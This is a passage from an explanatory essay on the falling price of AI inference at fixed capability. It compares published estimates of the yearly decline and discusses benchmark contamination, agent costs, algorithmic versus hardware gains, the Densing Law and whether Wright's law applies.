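Tracked from month to month, the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Customers got more for their money because new models cost about as much as the weaker ones they replaced. Half of the index's total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

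Part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold exists because Zhu's index counts every model equally, including those that hardly anyone buys. Zhu also examined 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Their prices at constant capability fell about 7-fold a year when weighted equally and about 22-fold a year when weighted by tokens used. Both estimates have wide confidence intervals, and OpenRouter's customers may be unusually quick to switch models. Still, prices of the models people used seem to have fallen much faster than prices across the whole market.

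Zhu's figures for the cheapest models are harder to reconcile with the other studies. The lowest price per token fell by only 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% among those above the 75th percentile. One likely reason is that models had passed both thresholds before the period began, so some of the steep early price falls had already happened. Another is that the price per token leaves out savings from shorter answers, which were very important in the Luna example.

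Settling the matter would require the price per completed task for each month. Zhu tried to estimate this but couldn't tell whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that had at some point been Roodman and Emberson's cheapest option. The result is therefore not evidence for or against their 13-fold estimate.

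The latest estimate shows a much faster fall. In an August 2026 blog post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, CatalystNeuro, a company that makes software for neuroscience data, used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen to about a thirtieth of its level a year earlier, and that the fall was speeding up.

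The post appeared three weeks after OpenAI cut Luna's price, while Zhu's main period ended just as the cut took effect. At any performance level where Luna was the cheapest choice, the cut would account for a factor of five in the thirtyfold fall. One seller's decision can change a one-year rate a lot, so this is weak evidence that the long-run trend has accelerated.

### Why the estimates differ

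| Source | Unit | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Token | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answer, with a human expert as backup | May 2024 – Feb 2025 | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson | Question | 2023 – 2026 | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Task | Year to Aug 2026 | about 30-fold |
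| Zhu, all models | Token | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, cheapest capable models | Token | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |

The measured rate of decline can depend heavily on the starting date. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had already fallen by a factor of 75 by April 2024, when Gundlach and colleagues' data begin, and it fell by only about another factor of four in the rest of that year. They give this as one reason their rates are lower than Cottier and colleagues'. The other reasons they give are that they count all the tokens a model uses and that they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single unusually cheap model like Phi 4 affects the result less.

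The estimated rate also depends on how researchers fit the trend line. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the price of a fixed score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a fall of about 64-fold a year. That estimate treats both the price and the date as uncertain. With the same data, treating only the price as uncertain gives about 33-fold a year, and treating only the date as uncertain gives nearly 150-fold.

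Prices per token exaggerated the fall when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, because these models used many more tokens per answer. By 2026, prices per token may have understated the fall, if cheap models could reach old scores with short answers. Prices per question or per task avoid both problems, so the 13-fold and five- to tenfold estimates deserve more weight than any estimate based on price per token.

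Appenzeller and Altman's figure of a tenfold price drop per year is a reasonable rough figure for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score in the first two or three years after a model first reaches it. For older scores, a drop of fivefold or less per year is a better guess. A customer who stays with the same model will probably pay about the same next year.

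## Does a cheaper benchmark score mean cheaper useful work?

People who pay for AI usually want work done, such as fixing a bug or writing a report, and a given benchmark score is only a proxy for that. The price of reaching the score could fall while the price of useful work hardly changed, for example if cheap models had learned to do well on tests but not much else.

### Cheap models on unfamiliar tasks

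Benchmark questions often end up on the internet, and developers train models on text from there. A model can then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also train a model heavily on questions like those in the benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

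The problem is probably worst among small, cheap models, which set many of the lowest prices in studies that track the price of reaching a fixed score. Many small models are distilled, meaning that a developer trained them on the outputs of a stronger model. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Denain also thinks that Epoch's older price trends, which gave the range of 9- to 900-fold a year, are unusually vulnerable to contamination.

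A good way to check is to use tasks that no developer has seen. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test with 91 private tasks, such as building a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of emails, chat messages and data files. The test combines a checklist of requirements with head-to-head comparisons to rate each model on the Elo scale used in chess. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much per task. The gap is real but modest, since a chess player with that lead scores about 63% against the weaker player.

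GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 did better on these tasks than their scores on Artificial Analysis's general benchmark index would suggest, while two of Google's Gemini models did worse. None of the very cheapest models came close to the top. Benchmark scores evidently predict performance on office work imprecisely, but they underrate some models as well as overrating others.

Price trends depend on a slightly different comparison, between a newer model and the older, more expensive one whose score it matches. Five weeks after the first results, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the same private tasks. At its "high" reasoning setting, Opus 5 rated slightly above the earlier leader, Claude Fable 5, and cost $10.41 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. The price of Fable 5's level of office work had therefore fallen by more than half. (The earlier article reported a cost of over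 $31 per task for Fable 5, so costs from the two dates aren't comparable.) Both models are expensive and come from Anthropic, so this is weak evidence about small distilled models.

For small models, the best evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less on GPQA and MMLU. The same was true on LMArena, where people ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers. If memorised questions explained the small models' GPQA and MMLU scores, these models should have done much worse on LMArena. But voters can be swayed by style and may not notice mistakes.

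*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark results, but supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either the benchmarks miss something customers care about, or customers are wary of open models for other reasons, such as privacy and support.

Even if scores were substantially inflated, most of the price decline would remain. Suppose contamination and narrow tuning make cheap models look six months more advanced than they are. At the average decline of 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye report, matching an old flagship's real ability would then cost √13, or about 3.6, times as much as matching its score. Over two years, the price of that ability would fall 47-fold instead of 169-fold, or about 7-fold a year instead of 13-fold. This correction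 applies only once, so it would lower the estimated annual rate less over longer periods, unless cheap models' scores became more and more inflated.

### Higher bills at lower prices

While matching an old score got cheaper, the best available performance got more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if inference gets ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times what the old one did.

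Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from bigger budgets. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend in GPQA Diamond scores twice, first using only the date and then adding the price of running the test. Among the models that offered the best value at some point, adding price reduced the estimated yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. A gain of 1.30 takes a score from 50% to 79%, while 0.68 takes it to 66%. About half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

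Price mattered less on the other two benchmarks. Adjusting for it reduced the yearly gain by 15% in competition mathematics and 19% in fixing software bugs. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for price made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time, so the estimate of one half is fairly uncertain.

Customers have also been buying better models instead of paying less. Demirer and colleagues averaged prices on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens sold. Throughout 2025, customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, with no lasting decline, even though the lowest price of a model in GPT-4's class had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. On an index of eight benchmarks, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

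They were also buying more. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear.

A made-up company shows how these trends fit together. In the first year, it uses a good model to answer ten million customer questions, at 1,000 tokens each. In the second year, a small model can do the same job for a tenth of the price, and a new frontier model (one of the most capable available) can fix bugs in the company's software. The company uses the frontier model to fix 60,000 bugs, at 100,000 tokens each. The prices are the output-token rates for three typical classes of model in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), and the example ignores input tokens.

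| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer questions | 10 billion tokens at $12 per million: $120,000 | 10 billion tokens at $1.20 per million: $12,000 |
| Bug fixes | none | 6 billion tokens at $30 per million: $180,000 |
| Total bill | $120,000 | $192,000 |
| Average price per million tokens | $12 | $12 |

The price of fixed performance fell tenfold, the average price stayed the same, and the bill rose by 60%. The company's old work now costs a tenth as much, and the rest of the bill pays for work that AI couldn't do for it before. Someone who compared only the most advanced jobs would miss this, because they would see the price rise from 1.2 cents per question to $3 per bug fix.

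Similarly, as lighting got cheaper in Britain, people spent up to about twice as much on it and got far more light.

Total spending can rise while prices fall, so a rising bill is poor evidence against progress. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports falling AI prices alongside soaring spending by OpenAI on its own use of AI for coding. Customers who don't need the best models mostly don't buy them. In December 2025, 90% of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index, while the best scored over 0.7. People chose models near the top for programming and much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

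It is less clear how much of the extra use comes from lower prices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. But this finding compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model and found that a 1% price cut raised a host's sales by slightly more than 1%. Some of those extra sales presumably came from rival hosts, so sales across the whole market probably respond less to price.

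If the whole market did respond that strongly, making a fixed ability ten times cheaper would raise use a little over tenfold and leave total spending roughly unchanged. Sellers' revenue would then have to grow mainly through better models and new uses.

### Will the hardest tasks stay expensive?

When an older level of AI performance becomes cheaper, customers save money only if that level is good enough for the job. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the most advanced work may become too expensive to be practical.

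One of Ord's examples is a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which did remarkably well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord explains that the model made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle and chose its most common answer. It wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a person would do for less than $5. Gundlach and colleagues put the model's cost at about $3,000 per puzzle.

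A few months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extended the argument to agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The research organisation METR rates agents by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ord divides the cost of running the model on a task of that length by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, which can be compared with a wage.

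A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily mean a higher hourly cost. If agents' tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same. It rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the length of the tasks.

Ord read the hourly costs off a METR chart of time horizons at different levels of spending. At their most economical, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models were much more expensive near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance levelled off, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Ord compares such results to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

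Ord calls the evidence moderate. He notes that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older model, so the true costs might be several times lower.

Dividing METR's spending limit by a model's horizon also overstates the cost of a typical task. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches when every attempt has the same spending limit, but many successful attempts cost much less. Some of the money goes to tasks much longer than the horizon, which raise the model's rating if it solves them. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of about $1.29, excluding the money spent on failed attempts.

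Denain replies that even if the newest abilities are expensive, they don't stay expensive for long. The reply is mainly to another essay, in which Ord argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) helps models mostly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over many customers, but longer outputs cost more every time somebody uses the model. Denain accepts much of this, but objects that Ord's analysis of agents includes only models that were the best available at release, so it can't show how cheap the same ability becomes later.

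Denain's main example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Since token use fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have roughly tripled.

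Denain estimates the general decline at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. He thinks it might slow, because a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent no matter how developers train it.

The two positions are closer than they look, since Ord also expects prices to come down after a delay. The disagreement is mostly about how long the delay will be. If an AI first completes a task at k times the price a customer will pay, and that price then falls by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is

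ln k / ln f

A task that starts out ten times too expensive becomes affordable after 12 months if prices fall tenfold a year, and after 17 months if they fall fivefold. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores, it would take more than four years. If each new ability arrives at a higher multiple of the affordable price than the last, the delay will grow, as Ord predicts. But when prices fall fivefold a year, doubling the multiple adds only about five months.

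### The cost of finished work

Agents often fail, and failed attempts cost money too. *Agent economics*, a forum post, builds on Ord's idea that an agent has a half-life, meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, h. It then succeeds on a task of length L with probability 2^(-L/h). If agents cost c per hour of task length and the customer keeps trying until one succeeds, the expected cost is

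cL × 2^(L/h)

A person paid w per hour costs wL, so the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than h × log₂(w/c).

At $1 an hour for the agent and $120 for the person, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to 6.9 half-lives long. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises that limit to 10.2 half-lives, while doubling its half-life doubles the limit to 13.8 of the original half-lives. Reliability therefore matters more than price in this model, but the post's conclusion that cost reductions alone can't meaningfully move the limit seems too strong, since extending it by almost 50% is a useful gain.

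The calculation also assumes that checking the agent's work is free. At 6.9 half-lives, the agent succeeds about once in 120 attempts, so finding a successful attempt usually means checking many failed ones. A program can do the checking for some mathematical and coding tasks, but a person has to read a board presentation to judge it.

When a person reviews the AI's work and redoes it if necessary, the average cost of a finished task is

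A + V + (1 - p)H

where A is the price of the AI's attempt, V the cost of the review, p the share of attempts that are good enough, and H the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a review costs $10, half of the attempts are good enough, and a person charges $100. A finished task then costs $61 on average. Making the AI ten times cheaper saves only 90 cents, but raising its success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the cost to $31. This may be one reason why customers have spent so much of their savings on better models.

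Human time was a large part of the cost in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $120 an hour, labour costs would fall by 45%, from $960 to $528. That is a much smaller change than a tenfold price cut, and cheaper tokens alone wouldn't reduce the remaining $528.

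Complete success is still rare on some realistic tasks. In the June 2026 results for AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 cost more than $31 per attempt and met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, which works out to over $1,000 per flawless result. This is only a rough estimate, because a customer could fix a nearly finished report, while many failed tasks might still fail however often they were retried. On 31 of the 91 tasks, Artificial Analysis found that no model scored above 50%.

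Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Hong and colleagues, the best models in October 2026 scored 65% on average. Hong tested newer models in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Eleven tasks at one research institute can't represent the whole economy. But if AI alone doesn't finish a job to the required standard, the customer still has to pay a person to complete it, however cheap the AI's part becomes.

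### Tasks with no earlier price

The price of a fixed score can also understate progress. Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a better one, and a customer compares what each would charge to complete a given share of some set of tasks:

| Share of tasks completed | Old model | New model | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 | $0.50 | twofold |
| 60% | $20 | $2 | tenfold |
| 80% | impossible at any price | $50 | undefined |

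How much cheaper the new model is depends on the level, and at 80% there is no old price to compare with, so a single figure such as "ten times cheaper" can't describe the improvement.

A price series for a fixed score starts only when some model first reaches that score. It leaves out the gain from models becoming able to do the work at all, which may be worth more to customers than the later fall in price. One solution is to start the series at the price of a human expert, as Erol and colleagues did when they studied the price of a correct answer. If an expert would charge $500 to reach a score of 80% and the first model to reach it costs $50, the series records a tenfold fall. This doesn't help with work that no person could do, because there is no human price to start from.

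## Why is AI getting cheaper, and does it follow Wright's law?

AI at a fixed level of performance is getting cheaper mainly because developers have found ways to get the same answers with much less computation. Better chips have helped too, but less. It is harder to say whether the fall follows Wright's law, because nobody publishes how much AI output companies have produced at a given level of quality.

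### What goes into the cost of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each of them. The cost of computing an answer is therefore roughly

n × N × c

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and c is the cost of fetching and using one parameter once. In a forum post based on prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide most improvements in inference into those that reduce N and those that reduce c. Reducing n matters too. Shorter answers accounted for a factor of at least 20 in the price drop between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

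Better chips reduce c. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

Lower-precision arithmetic also reduces c. Each parameter is a number, which a chip can store with more or fewer digits. Hosts used to run most models with 16 bits per parameter, and many now use eight or four. Halving the bits halves the data the chip has to fetch, and recent chips can also do about twice as many operations per second on the shorter numbers. Rounding the parameters makes the model slightly worse, which limits how few bits hosts can use.

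Batching means answering many customers at once. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, and a chip can read 3,500 gigabytes per second from memory. The chip can read the whole model 50 times a second, once per token, so a single customer gets at most 50 tokens a second. But the chip can use each parameter it fetches for many conversations. With 40 customers, it can write up to 2,000 tokens a second for almost the same cost per hour, so each token costs about a fortieth as much. The saving stops growing when the chip can't do the arithmetic any faster, or when its memory fills up with the working data it keeps for each conversation, which several other improvements make smaller. A busy host has lower unit costs than a quiet one because it has enough customers to fill its batches.

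The simplest way to reduce N is to use only part of the model for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. The host still has to keep all 671 billion in memory, so the design is most economical when the model serves many customers.

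Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value among open-weight models in November 2025 at medium and high scores on GPQA Diamond. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were still the cheapest at the lowest scores. Experts may need a minimum size to be useful, which would rule out dividing up a small model. But the mixture-of-experts models were mostly newer and probably had better training data, so the comparison can't show how much the design itself saves.

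Developers can also make answers cheaper by training a small model for longer. A common rule of thumb is that a fixed training budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many. Training a larger model to the same quality would have cost less, but the smaller model costs less to run each time it answers.

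Distillation from a stronger model has a similar effect. The stronger model's answers are often better training data than ordinary text from the web, so the small model learns more than it otherwise would.

### Separating chips from methods

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the cost of inference about threefold a year, while better chips reduce it about 1.3-fold. Nobody outside the AI companies can observe these costs, so the estimate relies on the prices of open-weight models, which competition between hosting companies should keep close to the cost of running them.

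The price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year among the open-weight models that offered the best value. Gundlach and colleagues divided this by the yearly improvement in chips and called the remaining 3.2-fold decline algorithmic progress, a broad term that covers better training data and distillation as well as new model designs. The same calculation for competition mathematics gives 3.3-fold. Prices fell faster when the researchers included closed models, perhaps partly because margins were shrinking.

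The hardware figure is slightly inconsistent with its source. The cited work found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. The calculation instead assumes that the cost of fixed performance falls by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. The result for GPQA Diamond is about threefold in every case. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5-fold, and dividing by Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1-fold.

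The estimate depends much more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Chips improved faster than that, which would imply that methods were getting worse. More likely, many developers of open models weren't trying to offer the cheapest answers to science questions. The threefold figure therefore describes the best methods available at each date rather than typical practice. Even for the best models, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

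The forum post reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new models at their mid-2025 prices. Since hosts ran all of them on current chips, better hardware couldn't explain why the newer models were cheaper. Among models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the lowest open-weight price fell 7- to 28-fold for each year of later release, averaging about 12-fold. A regression that included more than the cheapest models gave a three- to fourfold annual drop. These figures are per token and don't account for longer answers, so they probably overstate the saving per answer. They still suggest that better methods matter considerably more than better chips.

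### The Densing Law

A research team at Tsinghua University tried to measure progress in N directly. Their paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, defines a model's capability density as

number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score / number of parameters the model has

If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the team calculated the density of 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025. The highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, a pattern the team named the Densing Law.

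Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows nearly 11-fold a year. If cost were proportional to N, smaller models alone would make AI nearly 11 times cheaper each year, which is hard to reconcile with a threefold gain from all methods combined. Several differences could explain the gap. Density doesn't account for the number of tokens in an answer, which grew a lot when reasoning models arrived. The Densing Law also tracks only record-setting models, which are the most likely to have inflated benchmark scores. And its data begin in early 2023, when progress may have been unusually fast.

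The university also reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell about 266-fold between the end of 2022 and August 2024, or roughly 28-fold per year. If the Densing Law accounts for an 11-fold fall per year, the remaining factor of about 2.6 would have to come from cheaper chips, more efficient serving and lower markups.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that factual recall is an exception to the law. It tested how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. Between September 2023 and June 2026 they gained about 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

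The paper calls this result a falsification of the Densing Law, which seems too strong, since the paper also accepts that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks. Small models seem to have become much better at working things out but not at remembering facts. Jobs that depend on obscure knowledge may therefore get cheaper more slowly than mathematics or coding, unless the model can look the facts up.

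### Paying for cheap inference with expensive training

Better training methods let developers reach a given score with less training computation, and better inference methods let hosts produce each answer with less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates of both kinds of improvement. It examines whether AI research could accelerate itself, and the answer depends heavily on how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

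| What takes less computation | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5-fold |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |

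The last estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over eleven years, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger. A developer whose training runs stayed small would have gained only 2.6-fold.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference estimate and splits the rest equally among the other three, which yields a gain of 2.5-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, from 1.5- to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli also concludes that the main language-model estimates for training and inference agree, because they are close.

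The agreement may be partly a coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the best number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. On that assumption, a method that cuts the training computation for a given score 2.7-fold cuts the number of parameters √2.7-fold, or about 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better training methods would then explain only about half of the 3.2-fold gain in inference. The rest would have to come from more efficient serving, or from developers spending more on training to make inference cheaper.

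Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference computation about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much computation for training. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and one cent per answer to run. To cut the cost per answer to a tenth of a cent, the developer would have to spend another $90 million to $990 million on training. Each answer would then cost 0.9 cents less, so the investment would pay for itself after 10 to 110 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that point in 10 to 110 days.

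For a popular service, this is a real saving. But the price of using an open-weight model usually leaves out the cost of training it, because the companies that host it didn't pay for the training. If developers train small models for ten times as long and then give them away, hosting prices fall, but the developers pay for the extra training.

This trade can explain only a limited part of the fall in prices. At 13-fold a year, the price of a fixed score falls about 2,200-fold in three years. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. Even if developers had used all of that extra computation to make inference cheaper, and the exchange rate had held, they would have cut its cost 11- to 125-fold. They used much of it to make better models instead. The trade could still explain a good deal of the algorithmic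 progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because that progress, at 3.2-fold a year, compounds to only 33-fold in three years.

Distillation shifts costs too, sometimes to a competitor. Suppose one company spends $1 billion developing a strong model, and another buys $10 million worth of that model's answers to train a small one. Customers pay less, and the small model does need less computation per answer, but its price covers little of the cost of the research that made it possible. If nobody funded stronger models any more, companies could still sell existing abilities cheaply, but distillation would have few new abilities to copy.

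Solar manufacturers also copied one another's ideas, but each still had to buy silicon and glass for every panel. Most of a panel's cost is in making it, so a price that stays low for many years is good evidence of a low total cost. A low price per AI answer is good evidence only about the cost of running the model.

### The implied learning rate

Estimating an experience curve requires both the rate at which price falls, m, and the rate at which cumulative output grows, g. If both rates are steady, the curve's exponent is b = m/g, as Sahal showed. When yearly output grows steadily, cumulative output soon grows at the same rate, so the yearly output growth rate can be used for g.

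No public figure measures AI output at a fixed quality. The best available stand-in may be Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. With a 13-fold yearly fall in price, the calculation is

m = ln 13 ≈ 2.56

g = ln 4.6 ≈ 1.53

b = m/g ≈ 1.68

learning rate = 1 - 2^(-1.68) ≈ 69%

The learning rate for solar modules is roughly 20%. The AI figure depends heavily on both inputs, as the table shows.

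| Yearly fall in price | Output grows 4.6-fold a year | Output grows 10-fold a year | Output grows 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (cheapest way to reach a fixed score) | 69% | 54% | 37% |
| 4.6-fold (best-value open-weight models on GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 37% | 24% |
| 2.1-fold (whole market, adjusted for quality, first estimate) | 28% | 20% | 12% |
| 1.7-fold (whole market, adjusted for quality, revised estimate) | 21% | 14% | 9% |

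The last two rows use Zhu's estimates of the fall in price across all models on sale. In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Zhu estimated a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or 2.1-fold, and a later revision lowered this to 1.7-fold. On either estimate, AI's learning rate is much closer to that of solar modules than the rate in the top row is. The open-weight row is probably closest to unit cost.

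Capacity is a poor measure of output because it measures what the chips could do, not what they produce. If better methods also tripled each year the number of answers of a fixed quality that each chip can give, 4.6-fold growth in capacity could support about 14-fold growth in output, and the learning rate in the top row would be about 49%.

Token counts would be a better measure, but companies publish them only occasionally. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. That roughly fiftyfold growth would imply a learning rate of about 37%. But it covers only one company in one year, during which Google added AI answers to many of its search results. Reasoning models also write more tokens per answer, so the number of answers probably grew more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reports that Fireworks,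 a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI sold through its API at the end of March, but Fireworks' growth can't be calculated without an earlier figure.

For a 13-fold yearly fall in price to match solar's learning rate of 20%, output would have to grow nearly 3,000-fold a year, far more than any plausible estimate. Either AI companies learn far more from each doubling of output than solar manufacturers do, or most of the fall in price has little to do with output. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same formula gives American milk a learning rate of 83%, and nobody believes dairy farmers learn that much more than solar manufacturers do.

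### Why the calculation can't identify the cause

The lack of data on output at a fixed quality is a bigger problem for AI than for solar. A watt of solar capacity was the same product in 1976 as in 2026, so analysts can add up all the watts ever sold. To do the same for AI, they would have to decide whether an answer from GPT-3 counts towards experience in producing GPT-5-level answers.

If each new level of performance is a separate product, its cumulative output starts at zero when a model first reaches that level. With steady sales, cumulative output doubles between the first month and the second, again by the fourth and again by the eighth. Wright's law ties price to these doublings, so the price should fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that pattern, with the yearly fall in price slowing from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years. But they suggest a short-lived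 premium as the explanation, and that would produce the same slowdown, so the pattern doesn't favour Wright's law over that explanation.

If instead all AI output counts as one product, there is only one curve, and it covers only a few years. Lafond and colleagues could separate the effects of experience and time because military orders collapsed, but AI use has grown throughout the period.

Research has also grown quickly over this period. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of about 2.4-fold a year for research staff at leading AI companies. Spending on computing has grown faster, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include computing for both research and serving customers, so they can't show which of the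 two made AI cheaper.

Tadepalli effectively fits an experience curve to research instead of production. Dividing the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff gives

0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, a "learning rate" of 52% (95% interval 27% to 83%). A curve based on cumulative research is at least as sensible as one based on tokens, and the data can't show which is right. Cheaper AI also attracts more customers, so falling prices cause some of the growth in output.

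There is still good reason to think that growing output helps make AI cheaper. With more customers, a provider can process requests in larger batches. A developer can also justify spending more on training a small model, because the cost is spread over more answers, and a company with a huge inference bill can justify hiring engineers to cut it by a few percent. These are mostly economies of scale and research paid for by expected sales, which also reduced the cost of solar modules much more than routine practice on the factory floor did. The kinds of causes therefore resemble those in solar quite closely, although nobody can yet measure how much each one contributed to AI.

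### Is AI getting cheaper faster than anything before it?

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity did in the century to 1973.

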